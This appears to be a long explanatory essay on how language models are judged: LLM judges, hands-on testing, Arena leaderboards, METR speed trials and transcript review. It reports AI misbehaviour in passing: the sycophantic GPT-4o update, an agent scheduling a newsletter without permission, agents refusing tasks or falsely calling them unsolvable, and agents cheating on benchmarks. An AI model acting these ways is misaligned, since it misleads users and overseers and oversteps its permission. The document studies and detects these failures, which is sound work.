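The judging is the weak point, because the three LLM judges included both of the models being compared. Without those two judges, GPT-5.1 still won 72% of the beginner's personalised comparisons, but its win rate for the advanced developer fell from 58% to 40%, reversing that result.

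The size of the effect also depends on which model writes the prompts. When Qwen3-32B wrote them, GPT-5.1's rate for the beginner rose from 4% to only 40%, compared with 77% in the main experiment. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the rise was smaller because GPT-5.1 was not a judge this time, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even if GPT-5.1 had always voted for itself in the main experiment, the other two judges would still have had to prefer it about 65% of the time to produce an average of 77%. The remaining drop of at least 25 points probably comes from the different prompts.

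Six graduate students also judged a sample of the answers. They agreed with each other 94% of the time on the original prompts, but only 40% of the time on the personalised ones. Their agreement with the LLM judges fell from 89% to 50%. The check on personalised prompts had just eight pairs of answers, many of them long, and several students admitted to skimming. The researchers call that check inconclusive. The students never saw GPT-OSS-20B's answers, so no person checked the rise from 3% to 77%.

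The experiment gives good evidence that an LLM judge's preference can change with the user's request and standards. It is still unknown whether real beginners' preferences would change in the same way.

### Informal checks in product teams

Companies that build products on language models also rely on informal checks. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who do this work. The interviews took place in early 2025 and covered fields including healthcare, law and education, at organisations from tiny start-ups to large corporations. Twelve began with vibe checks, which one called "irreplaceable". Only three could explain at all clearly what they did.

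One interviewee, who designed a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters. She asked herself whether each reply would sound like that character if she said it out loud, then scored it out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. Another tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of replies for users to rate.

The teams made little use of general benchmarks. Some looked at public rankings to narrow down their choice of model, but none ran a broad set of benchmarks such as MMLU on their product. One interviewee described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for the team's purposes. A general benchmark has little to do with a narrow job like transcribing medical conversations, where one wrong word can invalidate an entire report. It also tests only the model, while these teams have to judge a whole product, including its prompts,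 its interface and the system that finds documents for the model to use.

Hands-on testing was also more informative when people outside the team did it. The developers of a training chatbot noticed nothing wrong with its tone until a young Black woman told them it was patronising. In another team's sessions, the technical staff thought a reply was a bug, but the user was delighted with it.

Knowing about a problem was often not enough to fix it. Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements, the gap the paper's title refers to. A developer who learns that a chatbot sounds patronising still doesn't know whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Numbers were no more helpful. One team didn't know what it would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness", a measure of how well the source documents support an answer.

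Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that manual checks may be necessary because models behave unpredictably and users legitimately disagree about some qualities, though researchers have often treated the checks as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. The interviews support the claim that practitioners find they need these checks. They are much weaker evidence that the checks work, because the study relied on people's own accounts and didn't compare the products of teams that used them with those of teams that didn't.

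### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, hands-on testers and metrics disagreed before a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company picked a handful of candidates that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. Users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

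OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some testers said that one model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process included no test for it.

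Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers noticed more. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language, and that it opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem but did not name it in their formal verdict.

OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It chose to launch, and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on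 Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release.

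Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. Lambert argues that a team with so many measurements can easily assume it has covered everything important. Lambert also has some sympathy for OpenAI's decision to release the model, because testers looking for an elusive fault can convince themselves that a model is good or bad.

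### What one case can show

The GPT-4o case is famous because the testers' unease turned out to be justified. How much weight such unease deserves also depends on how often testers worry about updates that turn out fine, and companies have little reason to publish those cases.

Let $\pi$ be the share of updates that are harmful, $h$ the chance that testers feel uneasy about a harmful update, and $f$ the chance that they feel uneasy about a harmless one. If they feel uneasy, the chance that the update is harmful is

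$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{uneasy}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one update in 20 is harmful and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those. If they also feel uneasy about 5% of harmless updates, 46% of their warnings are right. If that rate rises to 30%, only 12% are right. The GPT-4o case shows that testers can sense some harmful updates, but it doesn't show how often they feel uneasy about harmless ones.

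It doesn't show that $h$ is high, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. If testers tried the March version before its release, either they missed the problem or their warnings didn't stop the launch.

Even a warning that is usually wrong can justify a delay. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so delaying an update for a few more days of testing would have been a small drawback compared with the possible harm. Vague unease about an update is a good reason to investigate the cause, even if it is a weak reason to cancel the update.

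The A/B tests also reflected human judgement, since they recorded the reactions of people who were using the model, and those people liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Compliments may be pleasant at first but irritating or harmful after a week.

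### What longer use adds

Some faults appear only in long conversations. After the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A tester who asks one sensitive question and gets a careful answer would miss this.

Other faults depend on how people work. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding tool Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour. The tool was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Anthropic said this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer could trigger the bug by returning to a session after a lunch break, but not during a 20-minute trial.

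Three faults caused weeks of complaints about Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, they did not affect the API, the connection through which other programs use the model. A benchmark run through the API would therefore have missed them. The complaints were also hard to interpret. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different symptoms because each fault affected different users at different times.

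Longer use also shows how a model gets to a correct result. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company investigated only after the reports became more frequent and persisted, and it found three bugs in its infrastructure. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a model makes two mistakes before fixing a bug, a test of the final result records a pass, even though the user had to wait through both mistakes.

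In both cases, ordinary use exposed faults that formal tests had missed, but it took weeks and a large number of users. Both also have the same selection problem as the GPT-4o case, since a company is less likely to publish a detailed report about complaints that came to nothing.

Consistency takes time to judge because a rare mistake may not appear in the first few tasks. If a model makes a serious mistake on 2% of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent tasks is $1 - 0.98^n$. That is 18% for ten tasks and 87% for a hundred. Someone who tries ten prompts on launch day will probably see no serious mistakes, and someone who does see one may conclude that the model is much worse than it is.

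### Why a verdict can take months

Goedecke's *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* starts with the release of GPT-5, when the general mood was very negative. Three months later, Goedecke considered GPT-5 and its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, very strong at agentic work and had come to prefer GPT-5-Codex to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hard problems.

Goedecke argues that benchmarks and vibe checks, the two quick ways to judge a model, are both unreliable. Benchmarks cover only a small part of programming, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do well on them. Vibe checks often use trick questions, which some strong models fail for no obvious reason, or artistic requests such as Willison's prompt for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. Such drawings make big differences between models easy to see. But if one model gets the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds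 spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which model is better.

Goedecke often tests a model on real work by giving it a task he is also doing himself, because someone who hasn't engaged with a problem can't tell whether a solution is any good. Each trial takes a lot of effort, which is wasted if the model turns out to be poor. Many people will therefore put off testing a new model properly, so it will take even longer to find out how good it is.

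A rough calculation suggests that a developer would need months to tell which of two models is better. Suppose one model succeeds on 70% of her tasks and the other on 80%. She would need to try about 290 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same tasks might halve that number, but at ten substantial tasks a week, 150 tasks would still take about three and a half months. She may need fewer tasks because she can see why a model failed as well as how often. The next model may also come out before she finishes.

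The essay relies on one developer's experience, and the GPT-5 example can be explained in other ways. GPT-5-Codex was a later model, so opinion may have changed partly because the product improved, rather than because people were slow to learn what GPT-5 could do. The example also counts in favour of benchmarks. Goedecke believes that the big companies release a model only when it beats its competitors on some set of benchmarks. If so, GPT-5's scores at launch were a better guide to its quality than people's first impressions.

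Goedecke adds that even patient users may stop noticing progress once a model is better than they are. A weak chess player loses to both a program from the early 1980s and a modern one, and without ratings could not tell that the modern one is far stronger. This seriously limits what users can learn from how clever a model seems, but it matters less when they can check the outcome. A developer can see whether a program still crashes even if she doesn't follow how the model found the bug.

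## Biases of personal impressions and user votes

Even a tester who can check every outcome usually has too few of them. Suppose a developer gives two models the same ten prompts and prefers the first model's answer seven times. If the models were equally good, each comparison would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 7–3, in either direction, would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{2\,(120+45+10+1)}{1024} \approx 0.34$$

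If a developer compares two models ten times and prefers the first model seven times, she has learned very little about which is better. By a two-sided sign test, two equal models would give a result at least this uneven about one time in three. The result does favor the first model slightly, because exactly seven wins is 1.8 times as likely if that model's true win rate is 60% as it is if the two are equal. But she would need at least nine wins out of ten to reach the usual 5% significance level.

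A true preference of 60 to 40 is worth knowing about, but ten prompts will rarely reveal it. The better model has only about a 5% chance of winning nine or more, and the worse one has about a one-in-six chance of coming out ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

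comparisons, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A preference of 70 to 30 takes only about 47. A personal test can therefore pick out a large difference in an afternoon, but leading models are seldom that far apart.

More comparisons reduce random error. They do nothing about errors that push every comparison in the same direction.

### Names and expectations

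Most people who try out a model know which one they are using. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025) tested how much knowing the source of an answer affects people's opinion of it. According to *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary by the Russian university HSE, participants read answers to real questions on topics from politics to programming, some written by people and others by models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers told only some participants who had written what. As the paper's title suggests, people favoured the models' answers until they knew that models had written them. The experiment compared models with humans, so it doesn't show how much company names affect people's preferences between models.

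Expectations can also change how people experience a model. In an experiment described by Scientific American, 300 people talked to a chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes and judged it as a mental-health companion. The researchers told one group that the program had no motives, another that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and a third that it would act nice merely to sell a service. All three groups used the same program, which was based on GPT-3. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that these descriptions strongly affected what people thought of the program. A famous brand or a high price may well have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test either.

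Low expectations may not prevent biased impressions either. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants used a sham AI system that did nothing and still believed afterwards that it was effective, even when it had been described to them negatively. Someone testing a chatbot could make the same mistake, though the sham system was not a language model.

The usual remedy is blinding, in which a colleague removes the names and shuffles the answers. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but models still have recognisable habits. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used language models to find traits, such as friendliness or humour, that distinguished the answers of Llama-3-70B from those of GPT-4. A simple classifier using only those traits identified the right model 80% of the time. An experienced user can probably also recognise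 a model by such traits without trying.

Judges also keep their preferences when the models' names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how strongly eight LLM judges favoured their own models' answers to 200 medical questions. With names hidden, the bias was 1.24 places in the ranking. Revealing the names reduced it by 0.09 places, so the judges must have been responding mainly to the answers.

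### Chosen prompts and striking cases

A tester's choice of prompts can determine which model wins, as it did with the LLM judges in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment. A person who always tests with the same kind of task will get consistent results and may take them as proof that one model is better in general.

People also choose which results to pass on. If 100 people each try ten prompts on two equally good models, about 11 will see one model win at least eight times. If those 11 post their results and the other 89 don't because theirs seem uninteresting, readers will see only strong verdicts about two equally good models. Screenshots of single answers are worse, because the reader doesn't know how many attempts came before them.

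### Long, fluent and cheerful answers

Some preferences are common enough to affect nearly everyone's hands-on tests. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities. This made the language models' judgments much better, especially on facts, but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. One likely reason is that a separate question about accuracy doesn't help people who don't know the facts.

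Votes also vary with the tone of an answer. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers to a prompt of their own. Arena studied these votes by having a language model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These figures don't prove that cheerfulness wins votes, since better models may also be more cheerful.

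Tone is only a rough guide to flattery, because a cheerful answer can still disagree with the user. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is more direct evidence about agreement, because users in OpenAI's tests preferred the updated model, which later proved sycophantic.

### How well developers judge their own speed

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is a good test of personal impressions because whether a tool saves time is a matter of fact, while preferring one answer to another is partly a matter of taste. The trial involved 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers described each task in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. They then recorded how long each task took.

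The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) restates the result. Their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points, and they were wrong about whether the tools helped. Each developer had done about 15 tasks, far more than most people try before forming an opinion of a model.

The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools, used by experts on familiar code, so it is not a guide to how much agents help developers in late 2026. The error in self-assessment is more relevant today, because a better tool does not make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without it.

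In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The figures are changes in time spent, so a negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
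| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a gain, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. AI would have saved the most time on these tasks, so the trial probably underestimates the gain.

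The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken. Some developers finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but regards its data as only very weak evidence of how much.

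METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked separately about the value of the work, because people can use AI to speed up work that isn't worth doing, such as building a dashboard nobody needs. Median answers to three versions of that question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

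Working three times as fast cuts the time a task takes by 67%, compared with the 18% reduction measured among the returning developers. The two figures come from different people and tasks, and the trial lost many of the tasks that suit AI best, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to these factors.

METR itself gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments have. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may be overcorrecting. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample has problems too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

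The respondents recalled their gain in March 2025 as 1.3 times the value, which is close to the speedup that developers in the first trial believed they had and far from the measured change. The respondents were different people and were estimating value rather than speed, but the similarity suggests that both groups may have overestimated their gains in the same way.

### What pooling can repair

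If one person's impression is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to collect many, as Arena has done since 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads two models' answers side by side, and votes for one or calls a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count.

Counting wins alone would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model $i$ a strength $a_i$ and assumes that

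$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-a_j)}}$$

A computer finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared this way even if no user has voted between them. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B does equally well against model C, multiplying the odds gives 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity, and the prediction will fail if C is good at exactly the things A does badly.

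Arena multiplies the strengths by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 50-point lead means a 57% win rate. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary, lists Arena's rankings for 16 to 22 November. In the main text ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the next model, and the top ten were within 26 points. A 26-point lead means a 54% win rate, and a seven-point lead means 51%. Detecting a seven-point difference would take about 19,000 direct votes between the two models, more than any individual could supply.

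Blind voting deals with several of the problems of personal tests. Voters can't be swayed by a name they don't see, many people's prompts replace one person's habits, and the dull results count as much as the striking ones. What remains is any taste that voters share. If $b$ is the error in a win rate caused by shared tastes and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single vote, then after $n$ votes

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

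Collecting more votes reduces random error but not a bias that voters share. If a preference for long answers raises a model's win rate from 50% to 55%, the bias is easy to miss after 100 votes, because random error is also about five points. After 10,000 votes, random error falls to half a point but the bias remains, so the ranking places the model 35 Elo points above an equally good rival with high statistical confidence. Dunlap and colleagues' results suggest that voters do share such preferences. Predictions based on their list of traits matched Arena users' choices 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

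### Publishing the best of several attempts

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names, which can bring selective reporting back in. Suppose a company enters ten variants that are all equally good. Each score differs from the true strength by random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what 1,200 votes would leave. The company publishes only the highest score. The chance that all ten errors are below some value $x$ is

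$$P(\text{largest error} < x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^{10}$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. This reaches one half when $\Phi$ is 0.933, which happens at $x = 15$. The average of the largest error is almost the same, at 15.4. The published score should therefore be about 15 points too high, although every vote was honest and no variant was better than the rest. In the November ranking, 15 extra points would have lifted the tenth model to third.

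Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed how common private testing was. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none.

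The researchers also entered the same model twice under different names, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, which had performed about equally in internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper reports the results inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

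Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much variants differ. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points. That seems roughly right for noise alone, since the noise with 3,000 votes is about 6 points, for which the calculation above gives about 14. Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish either score will publish the higher one.

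Votes cast after a model's release reduce this kind of inflation. If a model has $n_0$ votes from private testing and $n_1$ from after its release, and the score uses both, the inflation shrinks to $n_0/(n_0+n_1)$ of its original size. The 15 points would fall to about 8 after another 1,200 votes, and to zero if Arena dropped the votes from private testing.

When 27 variants really differ, choosing the one voters like most also selects for long, charming answers. Arena regards it as a good thing if testing helps a company find its best model, but "best" here means most liked by voters. More votes won't remove the bias toward length and charm, because new voters have the same tastes.

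Singh and colleagues suspected that companies also train on data from the site. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers trained a model on 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts scored by an LLM judge, with no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that companies can train for Arena-style prompts, but not how many points they would gain on Arena itself.

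### The Llama 4 variant

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place on Arena. This confused users, who didn't find it that good, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the controversy. The version on Arena differed from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

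People did like the answers they voted for, but they and Arena wrongly assumed that the score belonged to a model anyone could use. The case also shows the value of ordinary hands-on testing, which alerted people to a problem that thousands of blind votes had not revealed.

### Taking style out of the score

Arena tries to correct for shared tastes statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

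$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-a_j+\gamma\cdot z)}}$$

Here $z$ describes how the two answers differ in style, and $\gamma$, which the computer estimates from the votes, is how much each difference matters. The researchers used four features: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, they used

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_i-\ell_j}{\ell_i+\ell_j}$$

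where $\ell$ is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An answer of 520 tokens counts as barely longer than one of 500, but 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference. If voters favour the longer answer regardless of who wrote it, $\gamma$ absorbs the effect, and the strengths $a_i$ and $a_j$ no longer include it.

Length had a much larger effect than the other features. When style was accounted for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. When a later version also corrected for tone and emojis, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank. SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard from Scale AI, also corrects for loading time because people may prefer an answer that arrives sooner (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*).

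The correction can go too far. A worked explanation of a maths problem is both long and useful, and the formula can't separate the effect of its length on votes from the effect of the explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised experiments would be needed to settle it. Some users also want long answers. The uncorrected ranking may be a better guide for a beginner who wants patient explanations, so it helps that Arena publishes both versions for text, images, search and documents.

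### Arena in late 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has done neither, so readers can't tell how many variants a company tried to get a score.

Other rules have become stricter. In May 2025, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Any model with votes from private testing now has a "preliminary" score until it gets enough new votes, though the policy no longer specifies how many. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena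 removes the model if they differ. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so outsiders have a reason to keep checking the data it publishes.

Arena has to keep filtering and correcting its votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters for repeated prompts, for people with unusual voting patterns and for prompts that try to make a model reveal its name. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had handled the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

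Rankings also depend heavily on the kind of task. Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first for text in November 2026, was fourth for building websites, 55 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was seventh for text, although the two rankings used different settings of the model. Even within text, most votes concern fairly easy requests, and Arena classified only 5.5% of prompts as needing expert reasoning. For someone choosing a model for legal research, the relevant category is more useful than the overall ranking, even though it has fewer votes and wider margins of error.

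Voting works least well for agents, because the user sees the result but often not the steps. Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, relies on signals from users' sessions, such as whether they download the files or have to correct the model, but users can miss failures here too. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* give the example of a user who asks whether a newsletter has been scheduled. The agent schedules it without permission and replies that it is scheduled now. A user who is happy with that answer has no reason to complain. Since November, Arena has had several LLM judges read every sampled session in full, including the tool calls, to look for such behaviour. Most models' measured failure rates rose, partly because the judges found problems users had missed and partly because Arena had also widened its definition of a failure.

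## How transcripts are reviewed and what they reveal

Arena's LLM judges found problems in agents' sessions that users had missed. But models tend to give unreliable answers when asked to read a transcript and judge whether the agent cheated. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for getting more reliable results, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give more detailed instructions in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Most of the latter group work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and others come from organisations such as METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two sets of advice can be combined into one procedure.

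### From a question to a label

The reviewer first chooses whether to test the inference from score to ability, from ability to usefulness, or from ability to safe use. This choice determines how much evidence the review needs. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes databases can check each suspected case by hand, so the main danger is missing one. Someone who claims that a certain habit makes agents fail also has to worry about false alarms, because missed cases and false alarms would both distort the estimate. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust an unexpectedly low score on hacking tasks. The tasks included Cybench, a set of 40 competition problems in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag.

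Next, the reviewer checks that the record is complete. Without the full instructions, nobody can tell whether an agent that searched the web broke a rule. The instructions may be split among the benchmark, the scaffold and the developer's own system prompt. Kirgis and colleagues also want the record to include what the grader received and how it decided, since the grader may have made the mistake. In the worked example, the researchers discarded empty and incomplete runs at this stage. That makes models easier to compare, but a reviewer looking for faults in the test would want to see those runs first.

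Then someone reads a sample of transcripts without a fixed list of things to look for. Dubois and colleagues suggest including passes and failures, runs that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In their example, this reading revealed agents that called a step "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. A search for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

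The reviewer then writes a labelling rule, or *rubric*. Kirgis and colleagues compare this to a funnel, in which the reviewer starts with a general question and adds conditions after reading examples, until the rule defines exactly what counts. The refusal rubric had four labels, for agents that tried the task in earnest, refused at some point but still made real progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused persistently and never tried.

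An LLM judge applies the rubric to all the transcripts. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs, can run such judges on thousands of transcripts at once. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is a similar tool. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a user can ask a question about every transcript and then have a model group the answers by cause. Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

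Judges need careful instructions. Some judges in the refusal example continued the hacking task instead of grading it. CAISI found that its judges often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts until it showed them the intended solution. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models review each transcript and rate their confidence in anything they flag from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. While developing the rubric, it preferred overzealous judges, such as ones that flagged every internet search. People can discard false alarms, but they may never look at a transcript that no judge flagged.

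People then label some transcripts themselves, preferably ones that nobody used to write the rubric. If $TP$ is the number of cases the judge flagged correctly, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the cases it missed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Measuring precision takes relatively little reading, because people need to review only the transcripts the judge flagged. Measuring recall requires reading unflagged transcripts too, possibly hundreds of them if the behaviour is rare. In the refusal example, the judge agreed with a researcher's labels on 99.0% of 400 transcripts. The researchers then noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They widened their definition of indirect refusal and checked the new version against the same validation set. This second check is weaker evidence, because a rubric tends to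 fit the transcripts used to develop it.

### Relating labels to outcomes

The last step is to compare how often a label occurs in passes and in failures. If nearly all shortcuts occur in runs that failed anyway, they can't have inflated the score. To see how strongly a behaviour goes with success, Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with the risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{label})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no label})}$$

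The largest public example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a common system for running agent benchmarks and used it for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. One puzzling result was that letting a model reason for longer left its accuracy unchanged or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. The researchers used Docent to label 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (research on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers). People who checked samples of flagged runs confirmed between 87% and 100% of the flags. The researchers didn't measure recall, so the number of cases Docent missed is unknown.

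On CORE-Bench, runs in which the agent failed to find a file and then recovered succeeded 28.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for other runs, a risk ratio of 3.0. Teaching agents to recover might not triple their success, because strong models may be better both at recovering and at everything else. Kapoor and colleagues say that to establish a cause they would have to save the state of a run at each error, correct the error and replay the rest, which they couldn't afford.

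Comparing passes with failures can also rule out an explanation. On SciCode, every successful run contained a tool error, as did 98% of failed runs, so the presence of a tool error doesn't explain why runs failed.

A strong association between a label and failure may also come from the rubric itself. On AssistantBench, 56% of failures but only 2% of successes had the label "environmental barrier". The rubric applied this label only to runs that ended without a final answer, which could hardly succeed, so the gap follows almost entirely from how the label was defined. The label is still useful for counting crashes.

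### Scores that are too high

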